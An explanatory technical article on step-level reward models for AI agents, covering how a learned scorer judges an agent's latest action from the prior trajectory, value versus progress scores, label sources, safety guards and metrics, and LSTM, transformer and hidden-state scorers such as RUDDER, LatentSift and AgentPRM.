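# Step-level reward models for AI agents: scoring the latest action from its context

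## What a step-level reward model scores

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running a command, clicking a button or calling a tool, and reading the result. A step-level reward model is a learned model that reads what the agent has done so far and scores its latest action. Developers use these scores to train the agent, to choose among possible next actions, or to stop the agent before it does something harmful.

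The score has to depend on what came before the action. Suppose a user asks an agent to move last year's reports to a backup drive and then clear them off the laptop. In one run, the agent copies the folder, checks file by file that the copy matches the original, and deletes the original, which finishes the job. In another run, the copy fails because the drive is full, but the agent overlooks the error message and issues an identical delete command, which destroys the user's only copy of the reports. A scorer given only the text of the command would have to give both actions the same score.

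### The inputs and the output

A step is one action by the agent, together with any reasoning the agent wrote for it and the observation the environment returns. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps on one task. The policy is the model that chooses the actions, and a rollout is a trajectory produced by running the policy. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) treats the whole history of observations and actions as the agent's current state $s$, so a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ maps a history to probabilities over possible next actions $a$.

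A scorer takes the same history plus the action that the agent chose. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents, writes the inputs out in full: the user's request $u$, the descriptions of the available tools $T$, the earlier actions and observations $H_t$, and the proposed action $a_t$. The score is then some learned function

$$r_t = R(u, T, H_t, a_t).$$

Everything in those brackets is the prefix, the part of the trajectory up to and including the action being judged. Some scorers read slightly more than the prefix. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning, action and observation as one unit, so its scorer also reads the action's immediate result. That result helps in grading the step, but it can't help prevent a deletion because it arrives after the files have been deleted.

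Language models produce text, so they need a small modification to produce a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. A discriminative scorer maps the text to a single number between 0 and 1. A generative scorer writes a critique of the step before giving a verdict, and the score is often the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no". If the model's raw output (logit) is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or about 0.88.

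### From mathematics to acting

Papers usually call these scorers process reward models, or PRMs, a name that comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on each line of a solution with feedback on the final answer. It found that feedback on the answer was enough to get answers right with less labeling, but sound reasoning required feedback on each line or something close to it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgments of single solution steps, which became the standard reference for training a scorer on step labels.

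Acting in an environment differs from writing a proof in two ways that matter for scoring. An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than an algebra error. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of emails sent in error and essential files deleted. Choudhury also notes that an agent's actions have uncertain effects, so nobody can list the future states and search through them, whereas the next state of a proof is known to be the old text plus the new line.

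It is also often unclear what counts as a "correct" action. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and immediately presses "back". The click was a poor decision, but it did almost no harm.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether existing PRMs carry over to agents by using three of them to pick among candidate solutions from an agent that analyses data by writing code. One of the scorers raised the agent's success rate from 32.67% to 40.00% with 16 candidates, but none of the three beat a plain majority vote. The scorers made two kinds of mistake. In one case, the agent's script ran without an error and saved a map, but the map lacked the 5.5 km buffer zone that the agent said it had drawn, and the scorer marked the step correct. In another, the agent guessed the name of a data column, got an error, and lost credit for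 it, although such failed guesses are how an agent finds out what is in an unfamiliar file.

### Four meanings of a score

A score of 0.8 could mean that the action is probably correct, that the task will probably succeed, that the action helped a lot, or that the action is probably safe. Two of these four quantities have standard definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a policy from rewards.

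Let the outcome reward $r$ be 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The value of an action is the expected outcome if the agent takes it and the policy carries on from there:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s, a, \text{ then follow } \pi\,].$$

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy might choose in it. Progress is the difference between the two, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

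$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

An action's advantage is positive if the action did better than the policy's average choice at that point and negative if it did worse. Correctness is only about whether the action contains a mistake, given what the agent knew. Safety is about whether the action risks harm, regardless of its effect on the task.

Take the backup task again, with a limit of ten steps and an initial chance of success of 0.60. The numbers below are invented.

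| Step | Correct? | Value | Progress | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies to a drive name it guessed; the error message lists the real names | No | 0.65 | +0.05 | Yes |
| 2. Copies the reports to a drive on the list | Yes | 0.90 | +0.25 | Yes |
| 3. Opens the reports one by one to read them | Yes | 0.80 | −0.10 | Yes |
| 4. Deletes the originals without checking the copy | Yes | 0.95 | +0.15 | No |

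Guessing the drive name is a mistake, but it helps the agent, which now knows the right names. Reading the reports is not a mistake and the task is still likely to succeed, so only the progress column shows that the agent has wasted part of its budget. The user asked the agent to delete the originals, and the task succeeds in 95 of 100 continuations, but in some of the other five the reports are permanently lost. An outcome reward scores that loss as zero, the same as if the agent had never moved the files, so a high value score is poor evidence that an action is safe.

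*StepGuard* counts a trajectory as safe even if it contains a source of risk, such as a malicious instruction on a web page, as long as the agent recognises the risk and handles it properly.

Researchers have argued about correctness and value in particular, since the two are easy to confuse. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) insist in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM should judge the current step, and that a model that predicts eventual success is a value model instead. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that correctness and value can vary independently, and that a scorer with a separate output for each performed better than one that scored only value. The case for scoring only correctness is weaker for agents, for the reasons the back-button example illustrates. Xi and colleagues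 train their scorer on both value, which they call "promise", and progress.

The argument for progress over value comes from *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). The paper considers beam search, which keeps a few partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and retains the highest-scoring extensions. In its example, one extension lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a worse position. Ranking by value keeps the harmful extension and discards the helpful one, because value mixes the quality of the action with the quality of the position before it. On mathematical problems, search with the paper's scorer, which adds progress to value, was more than 8% more accurate than picking among finished solutions with an outcome scorer.

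Both quantities, though, depend on which policy finishes the task. A very strong policy can recover from almost any step and a very weak one fails from everywhere, so in both cases every step looks like zero progress. Measuring progress under the policy in training doesn't help either. Setlur and colleagues show that adding this measure to the outcome reward leads to the same updates as the outcome reward alone, since the standard algorithm already computes it implicitly. They therefore measure progress under a different policy, the "prover", and find that a prover somewhat weaker than the policy in training can still be useful.

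Xi and colleagues, like Setlur and colleagues, calculate progress by subtracting the previous action's value score from the current action's. This shortcut is exact if the environment is deterministic and the only reward comes at the end. If the environment is partly random, the shortcut credits the agent for luck. For example, when a search engine happens to return the right page at the top, the chance of success jumps before the agent acts again, but the next action gets the credit.

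### Where the labels come from

Training a scorer requires examples of actions with scores. People can read a trajectory and mark each step, as they did for PRM800K. A program can run the policy many times and count how often the runs that contain an action succeed, which is how Choudhury labels steps. Another language model can judge each step. Copying the final outcome of a trajectory to every step in it takes the least work.

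What a score means depends partly on the source of the training labels. Zhang and colleagues trained scorers for mathematics on labels from people, from a model judge and from rollouts, and then tested them on two tasks. The first was to find the first wrong step in a solution, scored on a scale up to 100 that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The scorer trained on human labels got 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the model judge's labels and 40.1 for rollouts, even though the human set was less than a third the size of the others. The second task was to pick the best of eight complete solutions, and the order reversed, with 65.9% for rollouts, 65.3% for the model judge and 64.9% for people. These differences are small, and a majority vote beat all three at 66.2%, so the reversal is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap in finding errors is large because rollouts measure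 value, and a policy can reach the right answer after a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one.

Copying a run's outcome to every step has the same weakness, but more severely. Fan and colleagues had experts mark agents' steps as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). In failed runs on BFCL, a collection of tool-calling tasks, 64.3% of the steps were correct and useful. In successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several lookups, 14.0% of the steps were wrong. Copying the outcome mislabels all of these steps if the label is meant to indicate correctness. The copied outcome is more defensible as a label for value, because it is a single noisy sample of how things turn out after that action, and averaging over enough trajectories removes the noise.

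### Training, selection, intervention

The oldest way to train an agent by reinforcement learning uses no step scores. The agent attempts a task, receives the outcome reward at the end, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did if the reward was high. A popular method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO runs the policy several times on the same task and compares each rollout with its peers. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group with rewards $\mathbf{r}$, the advantage is

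$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}.$$

If four of eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so that success gets about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all rollouts have the same outcome. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the differences from the mean are zero and the group provides no training signal.

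GRPO then gives every piece of text in a rollout that same number. In a successful run of the backup task, reading the reports earns as much credit as copying them. A step-level reward model can correct this. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) subtract the group average from the step scores and add the result to the outcome advantage, so steps within one run receive different credit. Another version normalises the step scores and gives each step the sum of the scores from that step on.

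Training happens after the run ends, so the scorer can read the whole trajectory, including what happened after the action. Liu and colleagues compare this hindsight context directly with the prefix.

Selection, or best-of-N, means generating several options and keeping the one with the highest score. Choudhury applies it at every turn: the policy proposes N possible actions, the scorer rates each, and the agent executes the highest-scoring one. The scorer can use only the prefix, because none of the actions has been executed yet. Xi and colleagues also apply best-of-N to complete trajectories, where hindsight is available in principle. This requires running the whole task N times before choosing a result, which is practical in a simulator or a disposable copy of a website but not for an agent that is sending real emails.

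Choosing among complete trajectories also requires turning each trajectory's step scores into a single score. Xi and colleagues take the score of the last step. Zhang and colleagues multiply all the step scores, which favours short solutions even when their individual steps score lower. For example, ten steps at 0.95 come to 0.60, while three steps at 0.90 come to 0.73.

Intervention means undoing, blocking or commenting on an action during a run because of its score. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and a proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. It lets allowed actions run and blocks the others, in which case the agent gets a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. A guard that works before execution can use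 at most the prefix. *StepGuard* also uses the full trajectory, but only to diagnose a run after it has ended.

### How to measure a scorer

Suppose a scorer rates the risk that each of six actions is harmful. Two are harmful, and the scorer gives these 0.9 and 0.4. The four harmless ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC is the chance that a random harmful action gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Two harmful and four harmless actions make eight pairs. The harmful action at 0.9 scores higher than all four harmless ones and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

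Blocking actions also requires a threshold. At 0.5, the scorer flags the two actions scored 0.9 and 0.6, and one of them is harmful. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 1/2. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the scorer flags, also 1/2. At a threshold of 0.35, the scorer flags three actions, including both harmful ones, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Lowering a threshold can never reduce recall, but it usually lowers precision, although precision rises in this example.

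Precision also depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are. For example, a scorer that catches 9 of 10 harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of 1,000 harmless ones raises 59 alarms, 50 of them false. Its precision is about 15%, which may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the action to a person for review, but is probably intolerable if each alarm halts the agent.

Calibration measures how closely the scores match the actual rates of harm. If a scorer is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 actions it rates at 0.8 turn out to be harmful. Halving all six scores in the example would change the calibration but not the ranking or the AUROC. This wouldn't affect selection, since the same option would still rank first, but a guard with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anything. A scorer with an excellent AUROC can therefore still make a bad guard until someone resets the threshold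 on fresh data.

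## Recurrent and attention networks that learn step rewards from trajectory labels

A network can learn step rewards from a trajectory's outcome label if it is trained to produce step scores that add up to that label. The network must then learn which steps contributed to the outcome. This is a better use of the label than copying it to every step, which mislabels many of them. Researchers first built such networks for games and simulated robots. Most are small enough that a reader can follow each calculation, and some scorers for language agents still use their ideas.

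### Rewards that depend on the past

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) introduces a task called Key, in which an agent moves around a square. The agent receives one point for each time step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The visible state is just the agent's position, which doesn't reveal whether it has the key, so no function of the current position can give the right reward.

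Researchers call such a reward non-Markovian, which means that it depends on earlier steps as well as on the current state and action. Choudhury's definition, which counts the whole history as the state, removes the problem on paper, but the scorer still has to find the relevant fact somewhere in that history. Early and colleagues represent the fact as a hidden state $h$ that changes as the trajectory goes on:

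$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $G$ is the return (the total reward of the trajectory), and $\delta$ is the rule that updates the hidden state. In the Key task, $h$ is 0 before the agent collects the key and 1 afterwards.

The hidden state can also be in the mind of the person who grades the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a holiday-planning agent learns from customers' star ratings. People tend to judge an experience by its best or worst moment and its end, so a customer's rating may depend more on the last day than on the second day.

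The method allows the hidden state to affect the reward but not what happens next in the environment. The key meets this restriction because it opens no doors. A backup drive whose lack of space is hidden violates it, because the lack of space also determines whether the next copy succeeds.

### How an LSTM carries a fact forward

Early and colleagues use a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to learn $R$ and $\delta$ together. This recurrent network processes a trajectory one step at a time and passes a short list of numbers from each step to the next.

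At step $t$, the network receives features $x_t$ of the current state and action, plus its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. From these it computes three gates, each a number between 0 and 1, and a candidate $g_t$ between −1 and 1. The gates control an internal memory $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory to pass to the rest of the network. Another small network, the head, turns $h_t$ into a score for the step.

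Suppose one memory number represents the key. When the agent enters the key zone, the input gate and the candidate are both close to 1, and the memory rises from 0 to about 1. The input gate then stays near 0, so the forget gate determines how long the memory lasts. After 50 steps, about 60% of the memory is left with a forget gate of 0.99, but only 0.5% with a forget gate of 0.9. Training has to find gate settings that keep the right facts for long enough, which gets harder as trajectories get longer.

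### How one label trains many scores

Nobody tells the network about the key. It receives complete trajectories, each with a single label, the return. Early and colleagues point out that this is a case of multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels apply to "bags" of items rather than to the items themselves. Here the bag is the trajectory and the items are its steps. Training minimises the squared difference between each label and the sum of the predicted step rewards $\hat r_t$:

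$$L = \sum_{\text{trajectories}} \Big(G - \sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2.$$

The error in the predicted return pushes every step score in a trajectory by the same amount. If the network predicts a return of 20 and the label is 30, all the scores go up, including those of steps that did nothing useful. The network learns different scores for different steps only because similar steps also occur in other trajectories, where the error can push their scores the other way.

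In this example, four runs differ only in which zones the agent visits. In the first, it collects the key and then spends 30 steps in the treasure zone, for a return of 30. The other three runs return 0, because the agent spends 30 steps in the treasure zone without the key in the second, only collects the key in the third, and does neither in the fourth. A network whose only input is the current position must give the treasure steps the same scores in the first two runs. Its best predictions for the four returns are 22.5, 7.5, 7.5 and −7.5, each wrong by 7.5. A network with a memory can predict all four returns exactly by giving a treasure step 1 point after the key and 0 without it.

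However, the labels only constrain the sums of the step rewards. If every agent that collected the key then spent exactly 30 steps in the treasure zone, a network could assign all 30 points to the key and none to the treasure, and still fit the labels equally well. Varied data reduces this ambiguity. Early and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories of random movement for the Key task and capped the share of each type of outcome, so that at most a quarter of the runs missed the key. They could do this because they had designed the task and knew which outcomes mattered.

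### Four networks on five tasks

The paper compares four designs:

- The *instance-space neural network* has no memory. It scores each step from the current state and action and adds up the scores.
- The *embedding-space LSTM* processes the whole trajectory and predicts the return from its last hidden state. It produces no step rewards in training, so Early and colleagues calculate them afterwards, by applying the head to the hidden state after each step and subtracting consecutive predictions.
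- The *instance-space LSTM* outputs a reward at each step and adds up the rewards. The training error therefore passes through the step rewards themselves.
- The *instance-space LSTM with concatenated skip connections* also gives the head the features of the current step directly. The hidden state then only has to carry information about the past, such as whether the agent has the key, and not where the agent is now.

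Early and colleagues trained each design ten times per task. These are the mean squared errors on the Key task, where lower is better:

| Network | Error on the return | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-space neural network | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Instance-space LSTM with skip connections | 0.391 | 0.001 |

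The embedding-space LSTM predicted the return best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the network with no memory. So a network can grade whole trajectories very well and still score steps poorly, and a developer who has only trajectory labels can't detect this from the training error.

Three other tasks use the same square. In Timer, the treasure takes away a point per step for the first 50 steps and adds a point per step after that. In Moving, the treasure slides from side to side. In Charger, the agent raises the treasure's value by waiting in a charging zone. The fifth task modifies Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The craft has to spend 50 time steps on the pad, then take off and hover above it until the 500th step. The LSTM with skip connections was the most accurate at both kinds of prediction, on average across the tasks.

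Agents were then trained on the learned rewards. Each agent also received the LSTM's hidden state as input, because the agent's position alone doesn't show whether it has the key. Agents that got the true reward without the hidden state did poorly.

In the lander task, agents trained with any of the three LSTMs learned to land, but only those trained with the skip-connection version reliably learned to hover. Their return from hovering peaked at around 200 points, while the others almost never earned any points for it. The agents that learned to hover also beat agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state was easier for an agent to use, and that some errors in the learned reward happened to guide the agent towards hovering.

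The lander results need some caution. Several networks got stuck in training because they predicted negative rewards, which this task never gives, so the published prediction errors cover only the best five of ten. The authors picked these five by their error on the true step rewards, which nobody would have in a real application. (The stuck networks also had unusually high errors on the return, so a developer could probably still have found and discarded them.)

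All the labels were also synthetic. A program calculated the exact return of each trajectory, but people find it easier to compare two trajectories than to score one. In the four simpler tasks, at least 30% of the labels generally had to be swapped between trajectories before the skip-connection LSTM did as badly as the memoryless network did with perfect labels. This robustness is encouraging, but human errors are unlikely to be random swaps.

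### Reward as a change in prediction

The subtraction in the embedding-space LSTM resembles an earlier method. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train an LSTM to predict the final return $\hat g_t$ after every step, and then pay the agent for the change:

$$\tilde r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}.$$

If RUDDER's predicted return rises from 5 to 28 at some step, that step receives a reward of 23. The rewards add up to the last prediction because the intermediate terms cancel. Unlike the embedding-space LSTM, RUDDER has a training target for the prediction at every step, so the differences between predictions are more likely to reflect what each step contributed to the return.

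RUDDER's step rewards differ from those of Early and colleagues, which reconstruct when the points were earned. In the Key task, the true reward for picking up the key is zero, because only time in the treasure zone earns points. Under their rewards, the agent's training algorithm therefore still has to learn that the key matters. RUDDER would give the pickup a large reward because it raises the expected return. In the terms of the previous section, this is a progress score, and it uses the same subtraction that Xi and colleagues later applied to language agents.

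Arjona-Medina and colleagues also explain why the memory helps even if the current state contains everything relevant. A network without memory predicts the return from each state separately, so its errors fluctuate, and each fluctuation looks like a reward. An LSTM's memory and prediction tend to stay the same until something important happens. *Align-RUDDER* (2020), a follow-up, says that the input gate opening is a sign that the agent has completed a subtask.

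At the end of each trajectory, RUDDER adds a reward equal to the difference between the true return and the sum of the step rewards. The total then always equals the true return, so the best possible policy stays the same however badly the LSTM has divided the reward. The method of Early and colleagues lacks this correction, and an agent that maximises the sum of learned scores without it will also maximise any errors in them.

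On artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods. Its gains on 52 Atari games were more modest, with higher final scores than the baseline algorithm on 29 games and lower ones on 23. According to the paper, LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and the Atari experiments used 500-frame chunks of the games.

A more recent test also found RUDDER's training erratic. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) used a task in which one decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average to learn the task, with a range of 1,603 to 10,936. Selvakumar's own method needed 1,532 on average. It uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, which works when the state is a handful of numbers. Selvakumar considers this test intractable for language agents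 and replaces it with a simple rule that picks out tool calls that change something.

### Attention looks back directly

An LSTM has to select what to store before it is clear what will matter. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps a representation of every earlier step and, at each new step, selects which of them to use through a mechanism called attention.

For each step, the network computes three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (These names have nothing to do with the key in the treasure task or with value scores.) To process step $t$, it compares that step's query with the keys of all steps up to $t$ and takes a weighted average of their value vectors:

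$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The restriction to $j \le t$ limits the network to the prefix.

Suppose a scorer is judging a delete command at step 60, and the failed copy happened at step 12. If the scaled match is 4 for step 12 and 0 for the other 59 steps, step 12 gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4+59)$, or 0.48. This weight doesn't depend on the distance between the two steps, but it falls as the number of other steps grows. In a trajectory of 500 steps, the same match would get a weight of only 0.10. Real transformers run many such comparisons in parallel and can learn sharper matches, but irrelevant steps still get some weight.

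Using a transformer to divide a trajectory's reward among its steps is older than language agents. In *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) trained one on simulated robots that received a reward only at the end of each run. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the agent scored 3,217, compared with 266 for the same training algorithm with only the final reward. They also tried an LSTM and a network without memory in the same role. All three beat the final reward alone, and the transformer did best. This isn't strong evidence that memory helps, because the final reward was the sum of ordinary walking rewards that don't depend on distant history. Liu, Luo and colleagues guess that the transformer did best because it was easier to train.

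Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, ran a comparison that includes the LSTM of Early and colleagues and uses labels from people. The label here is a choice between two short trajectory segments. The network gives every step a reward $\hat r_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$, computes a total $S = \sum_t w_t \hat r_t$ for each segment, and predicts that the person prefers segment 1 with probability

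$$P = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_0} + e^{S_1}}.$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so the scorer can use steps after $t$ while it learns from people's choices. The agent later trains on just the reward $\hat r_t$, which depends only on the prefix.

The results are averages over eight runs with human labels. In AntMaze, the agent steers a four-legged robot through a maze. The last column shows results for agents that had the true reward.

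| Tasks | No memory | LSTM | Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Robot arm | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

The transformer does clearly better on AntMaze, but Kim and colleagues changed two things at once. The two older designs weigh every step equally, so the gain might come from the importance weights rather than from attention to earlier steps. Kim and colleagues also gave the preferences themselves. Still, the LSTM's weak results on AntMaze are a reason for caution about Early and colleagues' experiments, which used synthetic labels, because both older designs did significantly worse with human labels than with labels from a program.

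### Memory, cost and interpretability

An LSTM stores the same small amount of information however long the trajectory gets, and each new step takes the same amount of computation. Full attention compares every step with all the steps before it, which is about 125,000 comparisons for 500 steps, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. But during training, a transformer can process all the steps of a recorded trajectory in parallel, while an LSTM has to go through them in order.

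Early and colleagues passed over transformers for a different reason. They wanted a hidden state that they could hand to the agent and inspect, and a transformer doesn't carry one forward. They limited their LSTMs' hidden state to two numbers so they could plot it. In the Key task, the points before and after the agent collected the key formed separate groups, and in the lander task the points were sparse around the 50th step on the pad. The plots were easy to read partly because the researchers knew in advance that two numbers were enough. The importance weights in *Preference Transformer* instead show which moments count most in the network's prediction, with spikes at events such as the robot turning towards the goal or flipping over. They don't show what the network has stored about those moments.

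### When the window is too short

Developers often reduce computation by giving a network only the last few steps. In *Promoting Simple Agents*, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) measured how such windows affect networks that predict the next event in a log, such as a hospital patient's record. The study shows clearly how missing context limits a prediction, but it has no direct bearing on the quality of step scores because the networks don't judge whether any action was good.

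One of their artificial logs repeats the pattern AAABB. The best possible accuracy, ignoring the end of the log, depends on the window as follows:

| Events visible | What remains ambiguous | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After A comes A twice and B once; after B comes B once and A once | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| 2 | After AA comes A once and B once | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| 3 | Nothing | 5 of 5, or 100% |

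Training cannot remove these limits. A scorer for the backup task has the same problem if the failed copy is outside its window.

A long enough window doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Bollig and colleagues also tested n-grams, which count what followed each short sequence in the training data. On five real logs, an n-gram with a four-event window beat both an LSTM and a transformer with the same window. With the full history, the LSTM improved on every log and beat the n-gram on all five. The difference was largest on the log with the longest cases, which average 57 events, where the LSTM scored 82.07% and the n-gram 71.90%. On the other four logs, the difference was between 1 and 2.5 points, so distant events seem to matter a lot in some processes and very little in others.

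The study's transformer also got worse on some artificial patterns when the window was much longer than necessary. The model had only one layer with one attention head, so this result is weak evidence about the large transformers in language models.

### Scorers for language agents

The inputs to these early networks were short lists of numbers, such as the eight that describe the lander's state. A step by a language agent can be a page of code followed by an error message, and a small network trained on a few thousand trajectories would have to learn to interpret that text before it could learn to score the step.

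Converting each step into a vector with an existing text model is one way round this, but the order of the steps still matters. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a paper on spotting faulty agent runs, first averaged the vectors of all the steps in each run and looked for outliers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed below 0.70 because one bad step barely changes the average of many normal ones.

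Most developers instead added a scoring output to a pretrained language model, as in the fine-tuned scorers of Choudhury and of Xi and colleagues. This works on any text, but a large model must process every trajectory a second time. With 16 candidate solutions to a programming task, checking the candidates can use more tokens (the units of text a language model processes) than writing them.

A small scorer can use the policy's own hidden states instead of reading the text again. Hidden states are the vectors that each layer of a transformer computes for each token. Attention mixes information from earlier text into these vectors, so the vectors for an action depend on the whole prefix. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) used them to choose among complete answers. Its small scorer averaged 71.7% on a set of code-comprehension questions,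 compared with 62.4% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads the text.

Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, adapted the approach to agents that fix bugs in software. For each span of reasoning or tool call $j$, a linear layer turns the policy's hidden states into a local reward $v_j$ and a gate $g_j$. The score of the trajectory is a weighted average,

$$q = \frac{\sum_j \sigma(g_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j \sigma(g_j)},$$

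where $\sigma$ squeezes the gate to between 0 and 1. Suppose that three spans have local rewards of 2, −1 and −1. A plain average is 0, but with gate weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 the score is about 1.45, which corresponds to an 81% predicted chance of success. The only training labels are whether each trajectory solved its task, so this is again multiple instance learning, with importance weights much like those in *Preference Transformer*.

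LatentSift combines this score with a second one that needs no trained scorer. The second score compares each candidate's hidden states with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed trajectories, and is higher for candidates closer to the successes. LatentSift keeps the higher-scoring half of the candidates, then uses tests and a text-reading verifier to choose among them.

Han and colleagues evaluated the filter on 500 real software issues with 16 candidates each. For the agent DeepSWE, it cut the tokens spent on verification by 62.1%, and the share of issues solved rose from 59.26% to 60.06%. For a second agent, R2EGym, the share solved was 47.73% with the filter, compared with 46.56% with that agent's own verifier and 48.38% and 49.70% with two other text-reading verifiers.

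The token savings are large, but there is less evidence that the scorer identifies good work. Keeping half of the candidates is an easy test. For DeepSWE, a random half still contained a correct solution for 93.19% of the issues that had one, compared with 97.72% for LatentSift. On R2EGym, keeping the trajectories with the fewest steps solved 47.60% of issues, almost the same as the full method. Han and colleagues scored only finished trajectories, so it is not yet known whether the local rewards would work as step scores. The Key task gives reason for doubt, because the network that graded whole trajectories best there graded steps poorly.

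The method also requires the policy's hidden states, which companies don't usually provide for their commercial models. Developers who build agents on those models need a scorer that works from the text alone.

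## AgentPRM: a language model trained on repeated runs

AgentPRM is a scorer that needs only the text of a run. Choudhury built it in early 2025 from two copies of Llama 3.2, an open language model, in the version with 3 billion parameters. One copy is the policy. The other is the scorer, which reads the history of a task plus an action and outputs a value score. The policy's runs provide labels for the scorer, the scorer's ratings then train the policy, and the cycle starts again. (Xi and colleagues later gave the same name to a different scorer.)

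### Labels from repeated runs

In the first stage of each round, the current policy attempts every training task several times. A program files each rollout under every pair of history $s$ and action $a$ that it passed through. The label for a pair is the average return of the rollouts $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ filed under it, counted from that action onwards:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k.$$

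Here $t$ is the step of the action, $T$ is the length of the rollout, and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, which is usually zero until the task ends. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and shrinks later rewards.

Suppose the task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and four rollouts begin with the same history and then go to shelf 1. Three of them succeed, 5, 7 and 10 steps after that action, and the fourth runs out of time. Without discounting, the label is 3/4, or 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is

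$$\frac{0.95^5 + 0.95^7 + 0.95^{10} + 0}{4} \approx 0.52,$$

so an action gets a higher label if success follows quickly.

Scorers for mathematics usually get such labels by starting new runs from the middle of a solution. Choudhury's method always starts tasks from the beginning, which makes it easy to run many in parallel, but it depends on different rollouts passing through the same states. Two rollouts of one task start with the same text, but the state is the whole history, so they can't share a state once they differ. Late in a task, most state-action pairs probably have a single rollout, and their label is just that run's discounted outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* that methods that group identical states fail in open-ended language tasks, where states rarely recur.

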